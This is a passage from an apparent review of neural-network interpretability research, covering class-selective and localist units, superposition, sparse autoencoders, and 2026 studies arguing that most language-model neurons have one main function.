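With the required gap lowered to 0.1, the last network had 33 selective units covering 23 of the 30 letters. In five repetitions of the whole experiment, localist units again appeared only in that condition.

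Bowers and colleagues think the list network with the small vocabulary handled blended patterns by outputting the most likely familiar words, a method that fails on new words. This method would not work with 300 words because too many lists could produce the same blend. Ignoring order, there are about 2 million ways to choose seven words from 30, but about 40 trillion ways to choose seven from 300. The network with the larger vocabulary therefore had to learn letter units, which also work for new words.

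Learning lists from the large vocabulary took 15 million training trials, so the selective units might have come from the difficulty of the task or the length of training. To test this, the researchers made the single-word task harder by cutting the network to as few as ten hidden units. Training then took 10 million trials, but no unit reached a gap of 0.5. They also rebuilt an earlier network that could recall new syllables and found 18 units above that threshold, but none in a network that could not recall new items.

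This is reasonably good evidence that holding several items can produce localist units in these networks, but weaker evidence that the networks relied on those units alone, because removing one caused errors on only about a quarter of the words containing its letter.

### A failed replication

Martin tried to reproduce the 2014 result with newer software and could not. In a first set of 40 networks, the largest gap for any word was 0.26 and the largest for any letter was 0.17. Longer lists didn't produce more selective units. The networks performed about as well as the originals without any units that met the 2014 standard.

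Martin then followed the original method more closely, starting with larger random weights and updating them after every list. The largest gap rose to 0.47, but list length still made no difference. With the settings closest to those of the original study, the networks did not learn the task at all.

The most striking result came from Martin's LSTMs, which recalled 98% of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary perfectly, even though their largest gap for a letter was only 0.04. Lakretz and colleagues found their grammatical number units in this same kind of recurrent network. Martin measured the units' outputs, not their internal memory, which could have held more selective signals.

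Martin also found many more letter units with the small vocabulary than with the large one, the opposite of the original result. This comparison is less informative because Martin counted any gap above zero, a test that is much easier to pass with the small vocabulary. There, each letter appears in only three of the 30 words. If a unit's activations were in random order, it would have about a 1.5% chance of separating some letter's three words from the rest, which gives about three such units in a network of 200. In the large vocabulary, each letter appears in 30 of 300 words, and the chance is practically zero. Martin found about 25 to 30 units with the small vocabulary, so chance doesn't explain them all.

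The comparison between list lengths doesn't have this problem, and its result went against the theory. The superposition catastrophe may still cause some networks to learn localist units, but a network can hold several words without them.

Gale and colleagues observe that AlexNet has no known localist hidden units, as the theory would predict for a network that only has to identify one image at a time. They add that the recurrent networks were far smaller than AlexNet, so the difference could also come from scale.

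A talk by Bowers, *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (2017), shows that holding several items can't be the only cause. He describes a network that learned to identify people from photographs of their faces, presented one at a time. Of its 500 hidden units, 16 were localist units for particular people. Networks that learned arbitrary pairings between random patterns had none. He suggests the difference may come from learning to give many different images the same label, or from something about the images themselves.

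### Why single units are special directions

Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Applying the function unit by unit makes the direction of a single unit different from a direction that mixes several units.

A later layer can undo a rotation made after ReLU, but not always one made before it, because ReLU can erase the signal. Suppose two units have the values 1 and −1 before ReLU and 1 and 0 after it. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, as in the rotation test from Network Dissection, the values become 0 and −1.41, and ReLU turns both into zero.

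Only a feature that lines up with a unit gets its own cut-off, which can remove weak or misleading evidence for that feature. This can favor lining features up with units during training, which fits the 80% fall in matched concepts when Bau and colleagues rotated a trained layer. It doesn't explain why a unit would represent a whole class instead of an edge, a texture or a mixture.

The training procedure can also make individual coordinates special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found unusually large values in some coordinates of the running state of transformers, even though no function acts on each coordinate there separately. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each weight.

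### Batch normalisation

Other parts of a network's design can reduce selectivity. Batch normalisation rescales each unit during training, using the unit's mean and standard deviation over a small batch of inputs:

new activation = *γ* × (*a* − mean) / standard deviation + *β*

The network learns the values of *γ* and *β*, the scale and shift in batch normalization. In Morcos and colleagues' networks, batch normalization lowered the selectivity index, raised mutual information, and made the networks cope better with the removal of random units. This suggests that it spreads information across more units.

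A unit can still be selective after batch normalisation. Suppose a unit's value is 10 for one class in ten and 0 for the others. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so with *γ* at 1 and *β* at 0 the new values are 3 and −0.33. After ReLU the unit is still active for only one class. Batch normalisation therefore probably affects selectivity by changing training.

Leavitt and Morcos consider batch normalisation an indirect way to study selectivity. It changes many things about a network at once, so a difference in accuracy might have nothing to do with selectivity.

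### Training data and objectives

Martin used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to test how selectivity depends on what a network has to learn. In one experiment, Martin mixed up the images and labels of some classes, so the network had to memorise arbitrary groups of digits. Average selectivity fell as more classes were mixed up, and the most selective units were for the unmixed classes.

In another experiment, Martin added a fixed marker, covering 40 of the 784 pixels, to every image of some classes. Selectivity rose for those classes. Of 30,231 hidden units, 12 perfectly separated one class from all the others, and each of those classes had a marker. However, average selectivity was highest when five of the ten classes had markers, not when all ten did, and Martin could not explain why.

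These results suggest that selective units form most easily for classes whose members look alike and differ from everything else. This might also explain the selective units in the face network that Bowers described, since photographs of one person share many features.

Which selective units form also depends on the task. Martin discusses a 2016 study in which Karpathy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in either computer code or *War and Peace*. Only the networks trained on code had units that were active inside "if" statements. The word "if" is a much stronger clue to what comes next in code than in a novel. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' scene network, the objects most useful for identifying scenes had the most units.

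Selective units can form without category labels. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selectivity*, examined networks trained without labels on a contrastive objective. This objective trains a network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. The networks developed units that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or written words. Removing these units harmed recognition in different ways for different categories.

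A contrastive objective rewards a network for telling pictures apart, and a unit for faces may help with that. But the network also needs pictures of faces to learn from. Le and colleagues trained their network to reconstruct its input, a different objective, and found that the accuracy of its face unit depended on faces being in the training videos.

### Selective units in untrained networks

Some selective units may need no training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) showed pictures to a network with AlexNet's design and random weights. Some units responded more to faces than to other objects, and a simple classifier could use them to detect faces. Other units responded most to other kinds of object.

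The same group reported units tuned to the number of dots in a picture in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021). Some units in a random network become more active as dots are added, and others become less active. A unit in a later layer that combines both kinds can respond most strongly to a number in between.

A network with random weights can contain face-selective units before any training. Its convolutional design compares neighbouring parts of the image, and faces have a fairly consistent arrangement of light and dark areas. Among thousands of random units, some will respond to that arrangement more than to others. Martin found that recurrent networks with larger random weights had more selective units before training, so some of the differences between studies may come from the starting weights.

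Selective units in untrained networks mostly have graded preferences and are not reliable detectors. In Le and colleagues' network, the best face unit before training did only slightly better than always answering "no", and training improved it considerably. A unit can have a weak preference by chance that training then strengthens, and a study that reports only trained networks can't show how much of the preference came from each.

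### Turning selectivity up and down

To find out whether a network needs selective units, Leavitt and Morcos added selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − *α* × mean selectivity index

They averaged the selectivity index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units did not dominate. They excluded the output layer because its units have to be selective. Training rewards selectivity if *α* is positive, penalises it if *α* is negative, and proceeds as usual if *α* is 0.

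They trained 20 networks at each setting. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, for two of the three designs and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, for the third.

| Network and dataset | Normal selectivity index | Effect of penalising selectivity | Effect of rewarding selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% at an index of 0.22 and returned to about normal at 0.12 | Accuracy fell at every setting, to about 25% at *α* = 5 |
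| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | No loss when the index fell by a factor of 2.5, and a loss of about 2 points when it fell by a factor of 20 | Accuracy fell by 5 points at *α* = 0.7 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | A loss of 0.5 points at a fifth of the normal index, and about 1 point at a tenth | Accuracy fell significantly even at *α* = 0.1 |

All three designs worked with much less selectivity than they normally develop. Reducing selectivity even improved ResNet18's accuracy, although too strong a penalty lowered it. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three designs.

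A network could reduce the index without becoming less selective. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 3 for its preferred class and 1 for the others, which gives an index of 0.5. Adding a constant 10 to every activation lowers the index to 2/24, or 0.08, but the unit still distinguishes the classes just as well. Leavitt and Morcos also measured precision among the most strongly activating images, which adding a constant doesn't change. Precision fell too, so added constants can't explain the whole effect.

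A network could also shift its selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. The researchers searched each layer for the most selective mixtures and found that these also became less selective under the penalty, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. Those layers may still have contained strong class signals spread over several units.

When selectivity was rewarded, some units in ResNet20 stopped responding to any image, which might have explained the loss of accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with an activation function that prevents this. Accuracy still collapsed, so dead units were not the main reason.

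The penalty's effect also depended on the layer. Reducing selectivity in only the first three layers of ResNet18 reproduced much of the benefit, while reducing it in the last three gained less than half a percentage point of accuracy at best. In ResNet20, a penalty on the last three layers lowered accuracy. Class-selective units therefore seem more useful near the output, where the network assigns a class.

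This experiment is much better evidence than ablation about whether networks *have to* learn class-selective units, because the rest of the network can adapt during training. But it tests only selectivity for the labeled classes. The networks might have kept many units selective for parts and textures that several classes share. The experiment also doesn't show why ResNet18 became more accurate. The penalty may have helped by limiting overfitting in some general way.

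### Corrupted and adversarial images

Leavitt and Morcos used the same method in a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020). They tested networks on images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, and on adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to cause a mistake.

Less selective networks were more robust to the ordinary corruptions but less robust to the adversarial changes. In the less selective networks, a change to the image altered the hidden activations in more independent directions than in the more selective ones, and this difference was larger for adversarial changes. The extra directions may give an attacker more ways to push the network towards a wrong answer.

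### Are selective units left over from early training?

It is unclear why ordinary training keeps producing class-selective units if networks can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues investigated this in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) by tracking ResNet-50 networks as they learned ImageNet.

Class-selective units appeared in the first few epochs (passes through the training images) and then became much less common, but did not disappear. Removing them did more harm in this early phase than later. Penalising selectivity early prevented the network from training well, while penalising it later had little effect on final accuracy.

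The researchers suggest that the selective units in a finished network are mostly left over from early training. At that stage the network behaves almost like a linear one, and a unit that favours one class may be a quick way to reduce errors. Later layers and combinations of units could then take over. The timing experiment supports the claim that early selectivity matters, but the researchers did not establish how it helps.

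The two studies used different networks and tasks, which may explain why a penalty throughout training did little damage in the earlier one. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, compared with ten or 200 in the earlier study. The strength of the penalty matters too, because a mild one may leave enough selectivity for the early phase of training. Both studies show that a *trained* image network needs much less class selectivity than it usually has.

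### Making specialised units on purpose

Other researchers have tried to make units more specialised, usually to make networks easier to understand. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018) added a loss for each filter in a late layer. This loss is lower when the filter responds only to one part of one kind of object, such as an animal's head. The method needs no labels for parts. The networks were somewhat less accurate than ordinary ones at recognising a single category, but more accurate at telling several categories apart.

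*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to train filters to respond to whole classes. During part of training, a learned gate lets a filter's output through only for the one or few classes assigned to it. The rest of training omits the gate, so the network also learns to classify images without being given their class. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

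This result differs from the sharp drop in accuracy that Leavitt and Morcos found when they rewarded selectivity. One likely reason is that the gates acted on a late layer, so earlier filters could still detect features shared by many classes. The alternating training may also have limited the loss. How much specialisation reduces accuracy therefore depends on where and how researchers impose it.

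For language models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried a different activation function in *Softmax Linear Units*. It multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax over the whole layer:

output = *x* × softmax(*x*)

If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. The largest input keeps most of its value while the others shrink to nearly zero, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons.

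In blind tests, the share of neurons for which people could quickly find a plausible meaning rose from about 35% to about 60%. The new function alone made the models worse at predicting text, but an extra normalisation step restored nearly all of their performance. That step can also amplify small activations again, and the researchers found signs that these carried other concepts in a form that was even harder to interpret. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from moving concepts into these small activations.

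In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In one model, which had to close a quotation in Python code with the right mark, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single marks from double ones. For simple tasks like this, the sparse models needed about one-sixteenth as many connections as ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

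Removing connections had much greater drawbacks than using the new activation function. For a model of a given size, removing more of them made the rest easier to understand but the model worse at predicting text. A larger model could recover some of the loss, but the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also had difficulty keeping the models easy to understand beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than large language models have.

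## Does a neuron respond to one thing or to several unrelated things?

Researchers have tried to make neurons more specialised because they thought that ordinary ones mix unrelated concepts. By 2023 this was the standard view, and many researchers had stopped studying single neurons. Cammarata helped to establish the view but has since rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, which argues that most neurons in current language models have one main job and that researchers misread the famous counterexamples. Two technical studies in November supported much of this, although Cammarata co-wrote one of them.

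Neurons now look much easier to describe than they did in 2023. How much easier depends on what a researcher counts as a single function and how many weak activations they ignore. A neuron can also have one clear function without representing a single person, object or class.

### Cat faces and car fronts

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. The best-known polysemantic neuron is a unit in the image network InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that this unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. You therefore can't tell from the unit's activity alone whether a picture shows a cat or a car.

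They also followed a car signal from one layer to the next, where it seemed to spread across several dog units. They concluded that the network was storing the car signal in those units in a form that later layers could recover. The last layer of InceptionV1 looked even harder to interpret, with almost no units that people could easily understand.

The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the layer's activation space and letting the directions overlap.

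### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and the network has to represent cats, cars and violins. It can give each concept its own pattern:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Violin | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, the three patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart. To detect cars, a later unit multiplies each activation by the car's value for that neuron and adds the results:

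car signal = ReLU(−0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2)

For a car alone, the sum is 1. For a cat or a violin alone, it is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Similar units can detect cats and violins, so the network can tell all three apart. But neither of the two neurons responds to only one concept. Neuron 1 is positive for cats and negative for cars and violins, while neuron 2 is positive for cars and negative for violins.

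The arrangement weakens the signals when concepts appear together. A cat and a car together produce activations of 0.5 and 0.87, so the cat and car signals both fall to half their normal strength. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel out and every signal is 0. The same blending causes the superposition catastrophe, but it does little harm if the concepts are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about three inputs in 10,000. Small networks trained on artificial data learn arrangements like this when the concepts are rare enough.

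Under this hypothesis, cars and violins are on the same side of neuron 1 because there is room for both there, not because they have anything in common. A list of what excites a neuron would then be of little help in understanding what the network is doing.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that neurons respond to several things from superposition, which is one possible explanation. In the rotation test from Network Dissection, for example, one new unit responds to both lamps and dogs after the rotation, but the layer still has two units for two concepts, enough to represent both without superposition.

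### Low scores for neurons

Two projects in 2023 seemed to confirm that studying single neurons was a poor way to understand language models. In one, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic examined a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. A rater scored neurons from 0 to 14 for how clear their meaning was. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it meant.

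In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, from examples of text that activated it. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real activations. Cammarata says that about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

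Both projects could have underestimated how consistently their neurons respond to one concept. A neuron can get a low score because it responds to unrelated concepts, or because the rater or GPT-4 failed to see what its examples had in common. Both studies also used models that were small even by 2023 standards.

### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues proposed a way to separate the concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. If *a* is the list of activations in a layer, the autoencoder computes

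*h* = ReLU(*W* × *a* + *b*)

reconstruction = *D* × *h* + *c*

where *h* is a longer list with one number per feature. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise

(squared difference between *a* and the reconstruction) + *λ* × (sum of *h*)

The second term penalises active features, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. In the example with three concepts, an autoencoder with three features could learn the three directions, so that a cat would activate only one feature.

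Bricken and colleagues obtained more than 4,000 features from their 512 neurons. The features had a median score of 12 on the same scale from 0 to 14. Much of the field moved from studying neurons to studying features of this kind.

The reconstruction errors can be large, however. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that when one of the best autoencoders of the time replaces the activations at a single layer of a language model, the model's predictions become about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In the comments, the researcher leogao basically agreed. Neel Nanda thought the point seemed true but the conversion to computing power was difficult, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

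*Methodological disaster zone* adds that training an autoencoder relies more on judgment than on established method, and that autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting and steering concepts.

Explaining a model's behaviour with neurons does not require an autoencoder, so it avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error. It also may not require a longer list of parts, because Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

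### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, thinks he and his co-authors misread both of the examples from 2020. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he now believes that the cat and car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also found no later unit that reads the combination of dog units in which the car signal was supposed to be hidden. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of that kind.

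The V-shape explanation would be easy to test, for instance with pictures that contain the shape but no cat or car. Without a test, such an explanation is weak evidence, because people can find a feature that almost any two things share after the fact.

The retraining experiments are better evidence. Cammarata blames the messy last layer of InceptionV1 on faults in the network's design and weak tools for inspecting it. He retrained the network with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. He found 99% to 100% of the units in the new last layer easy to interpret.

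He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that units in the smallest ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one unit for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate units for specific cars. If networks use superposition when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have mixed the most unrelated things.

This is fairly strong evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. But "easy to interpret" is a judgement, and a researcher who expects units to make sense may judge them too generously. A blind test like the one for softmax linear units, in which raters don't know which network a unit comes from, would make the comparison more convincing. Language models also have to represent many more concepts than a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, so they may be more likely to use one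 neuron for several concepts.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. When he retrained the original design of InceptionV1 and followed its least readable units, he found that even these came to detect related things rather than unrelated ones.

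### Counting jobs by pole

In most current language models, a neuron can have a large negative activation as well as a large positive one. Instead of one input vector it has two, and its activation is

*a* = SiLU(*x* · *w*_gate) × (*x* · *w*_up)

where *x* is the running state. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones almost to zero. If *x* · *w*_gate is 3, the gate is open and SiLU returns about 2.9. The activation is then about 5.7 if *x* · *w*_up is 2, and −5.7 if it is −2. If *x* · *w*_gate is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is close to zero either way.

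A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the running state and a negative one adds the opposite vector, so the two signs can do different work. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and counts the poles separately. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates these shares:

| What the pole does | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
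| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look more specialised than counting whole neurons. A neuron that activates positively for French and negatively for tennis would count as two specialised poles. If 10% of poles aren't specialised, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one unspecialised pole, depending on how often both of a neuron's poles are unspecialised.

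The example with cats, cars and violins shows another limit of the method. The positive side of neuron 1 responds only to cats, the positive side of neuron 2 only to cars, and the negative side of neuron 2 only to violins. Three of the four poles therefore respond to only one concept each, even though the layer uses superposition by design. A network with many more concepts per neuron would have far fewer such poles, so a figure of 90% is still evidence against heavy superposition, though it doesn't rule out a milder form.

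The result also depends on whether a researcher includes weak activations. Cammarata describes a Trump neuron that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he considers only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any of these numbers as precise and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

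The increase from 1.7% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026 doesn't measure how much neurons have changed, because the models, tools and standards were all different. Bills and colleagues asked whether a description predicted a neuron's activations, while Cammarata asks whether each pole has one main function.

### Removing the weak activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the weak activations directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The paper, which Cammarata co-wrote, is the technical companion to his essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

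Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above about the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

This makes it more reasonable to describe a neuron by its strong activations. The result is partly expected, because setting a small number to zero changes little. A small percentage can also mean a noticeable loss of ability. As Bushnaq pointed out about autoencoders, a given increase in loss is much more serious for a model whose loss is already low.

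### Grouping a neuron's uses into modes

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different things a neuron does. They traced which earlier parts of the model drove each strong activation and which later parts used the result, and grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". So two texts that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the model handles them in the same way.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The rest had only a few important modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

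This method is better than asking a person whether a list of texts has a common theme, because it depends on what the model does with the neuron. But the researchers still have to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode. A looser rule would merge Colorado with tornadoes, and a stricter one might split Colorado into its cities, its sports teams and its weather.

### Testing the descriptions

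If a neuron responds mainly to one thing, a short description of that thing should predict when the neuron is active. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways.

In the detection test, another model read a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison for a Colorado neuron, since almost none of it will be about Colorado. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. Rarity also matters, as it did for image classes. If a neuron is active in only one passage in 1,000, a judge with 95% accuracy would be wrong about most of the passages where it predicted activity.

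A simulation test measured how much of the neuron's work the description captures. A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the predicted activations in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

score = damage repaired by the predicted activations / most damage that could be repaired

The score was 73%. For instance, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of that increase, the predicted activations would undo about 0.006. This score is more informative than a correlation between predicted and real activations because mistakes count for more where the model depends on the neuron. It also shows that the descriptions leave out something that matters.

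Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description captures one thing the neuron responds to. But such text, like the synthetic pictures that excite units in image networks, can't show that the neuron responds to nothing else.

### What a neuron adds

Another way to judge a neuron is by its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came out about two weeks after Goodfire's paper. They start from the observation that many different inputs can activate a neuron, but it always adds the same vector or its opposite.

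To read that vector, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced in July. It estimates how a small change in the running state at one layer would affect the words the model is ready to produce. Averaging these estimates over many positions in text gives a matrix *J* for each layer. If *v* is the neuron's output vector, then

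effect on each word's score ≈ *J* × *v*

The words with the largest scores suggest what the neuron contributes.

A neuron can look different when judged by its inputs than when judged by its effect on the output. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when a prompt asks about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at the inputs might call it polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention "John". The neuron's activations are negative in these cases, so a search limited to positive activations would also miss this effect.

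Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This addresses an earlier worry that researchers would have to learn a new code for every layer.

The 1% figure covers only neurons that add unrelated concepts at once, so some of the other 99% may still have more than one use across all text. For example, a neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. The figure also depends on the J-lens reading the vectors correctly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions add a lot of noise to the average used to build the lens, and propose a version that mostly discards those positions.

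Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons before Llama recalled a fact incorrectly, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The code for a fact can therefore be distributed across neurons that are individually interpretable. Similarly, VGG-16 recognised ski resorts using units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Shone and Dunlap's finding also fits the weak results for entity cells in Llama-3.1-8B, where only five of 200 names passed both of Yona and colleagues' tests.

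### How many neurons does a prediction need?

The sparsity result from Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same feed-forward block in each layer. For each model, the study measured how many of the most active neurons had to stay on per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

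Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. The other families showed smaller increases:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
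|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons had a clear label, a person could not read through them all to explain one token. The count probably overstates the problem somewhat. The study ranked neurons by activation strength rather than by their effect on the prediction, so it may have kept some that hardly matter. A fixed percentage is also a stricter limit for a better model. A 2.9% rise in loss is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.

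Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. Arora and colleagues studied the narrower problem, since their circuits cover specific tasks.

inneratom-ai also questions the original figure of 92.2%. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose for a token. The model has another expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. Counting that shared expert, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same limit. The model is still sparse by this count, but less so than the headline number suggests.

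The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly sports text to one expert, a neuron there may seem to respond only to hockey because it never receives very different text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai used a standard algorithm instead of the router to group the same tokens by similarity. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the text. The study has not checked this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

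### What counts as one thing?

Most of these results depend on a decision about which things are related. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a unit that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. The unit would become more active when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. An observer who had never heard of entropy would think these events were unrelated and call the unit polysemantic, although it tracks only one quantity.

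People can just as easily make the opposite mistake and see a theme that isn't there. Someone determined to find one can connect cat faces with car fronts, or Colorado with tornadoes. The best protection is to use the proposed theme to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs, and the tests by Tigges and colleagues are a good start. Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B has not been independently tested, although inneratom-ai plans to do so.

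The results of such tests also depend on the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what prompts and documents Goodfire used, because people mostly want to understand a model to anticipate surprising behaviour. The post lists inputs for which the neat descriptions might fail, including gibberish, malicious prompts, tokens known to confuse models, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary web pages might behave differently on these inputs.

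Researchers who worked on the older methods have been cautious. *Media Monitor* reports that Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and defended autoencoders in 2024, finds Cammarata's work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

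Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because someone can know the main function of most neurons without knowing how the model combines them to write a proof or tell a lie. Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### One main job is not one class

A neuron can have one main function and still fail every test for a grandmother cell. If the InceptionV1 unit does detect a V shape, it has one simple function, but it responds to at least two classes and represents neither. The "John" neuron has a clear effect on the model's output, but it has that effect whether the name refers to a saint or a password cracker, so it doesn't represent one person.

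People can fully understand a distributed code if they know what each unit contributes, as with the letter units in the 1981 reading model. The debate over polysemantic neurons is therefore mostly about whether individual units make sense, rather than whether one unit is enough to identify a thing, which is the question in the debate over grandmother cells.

Some of the neurons that Cammarata describes could be grandmother cells in the loose sense. Bowers would still count the Trump neuron as one if it responded weakly to MAGA hats, provided that some threshold separated those responses from its responses to Trump himself. An audit that finds that the neuron responds mainly to Trump doesn't show whether such a threshold exists, whether the neuron responds to every mention of Trump, or whether the model relies on it.

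## Do selective units help people explain, predict or steer a model?

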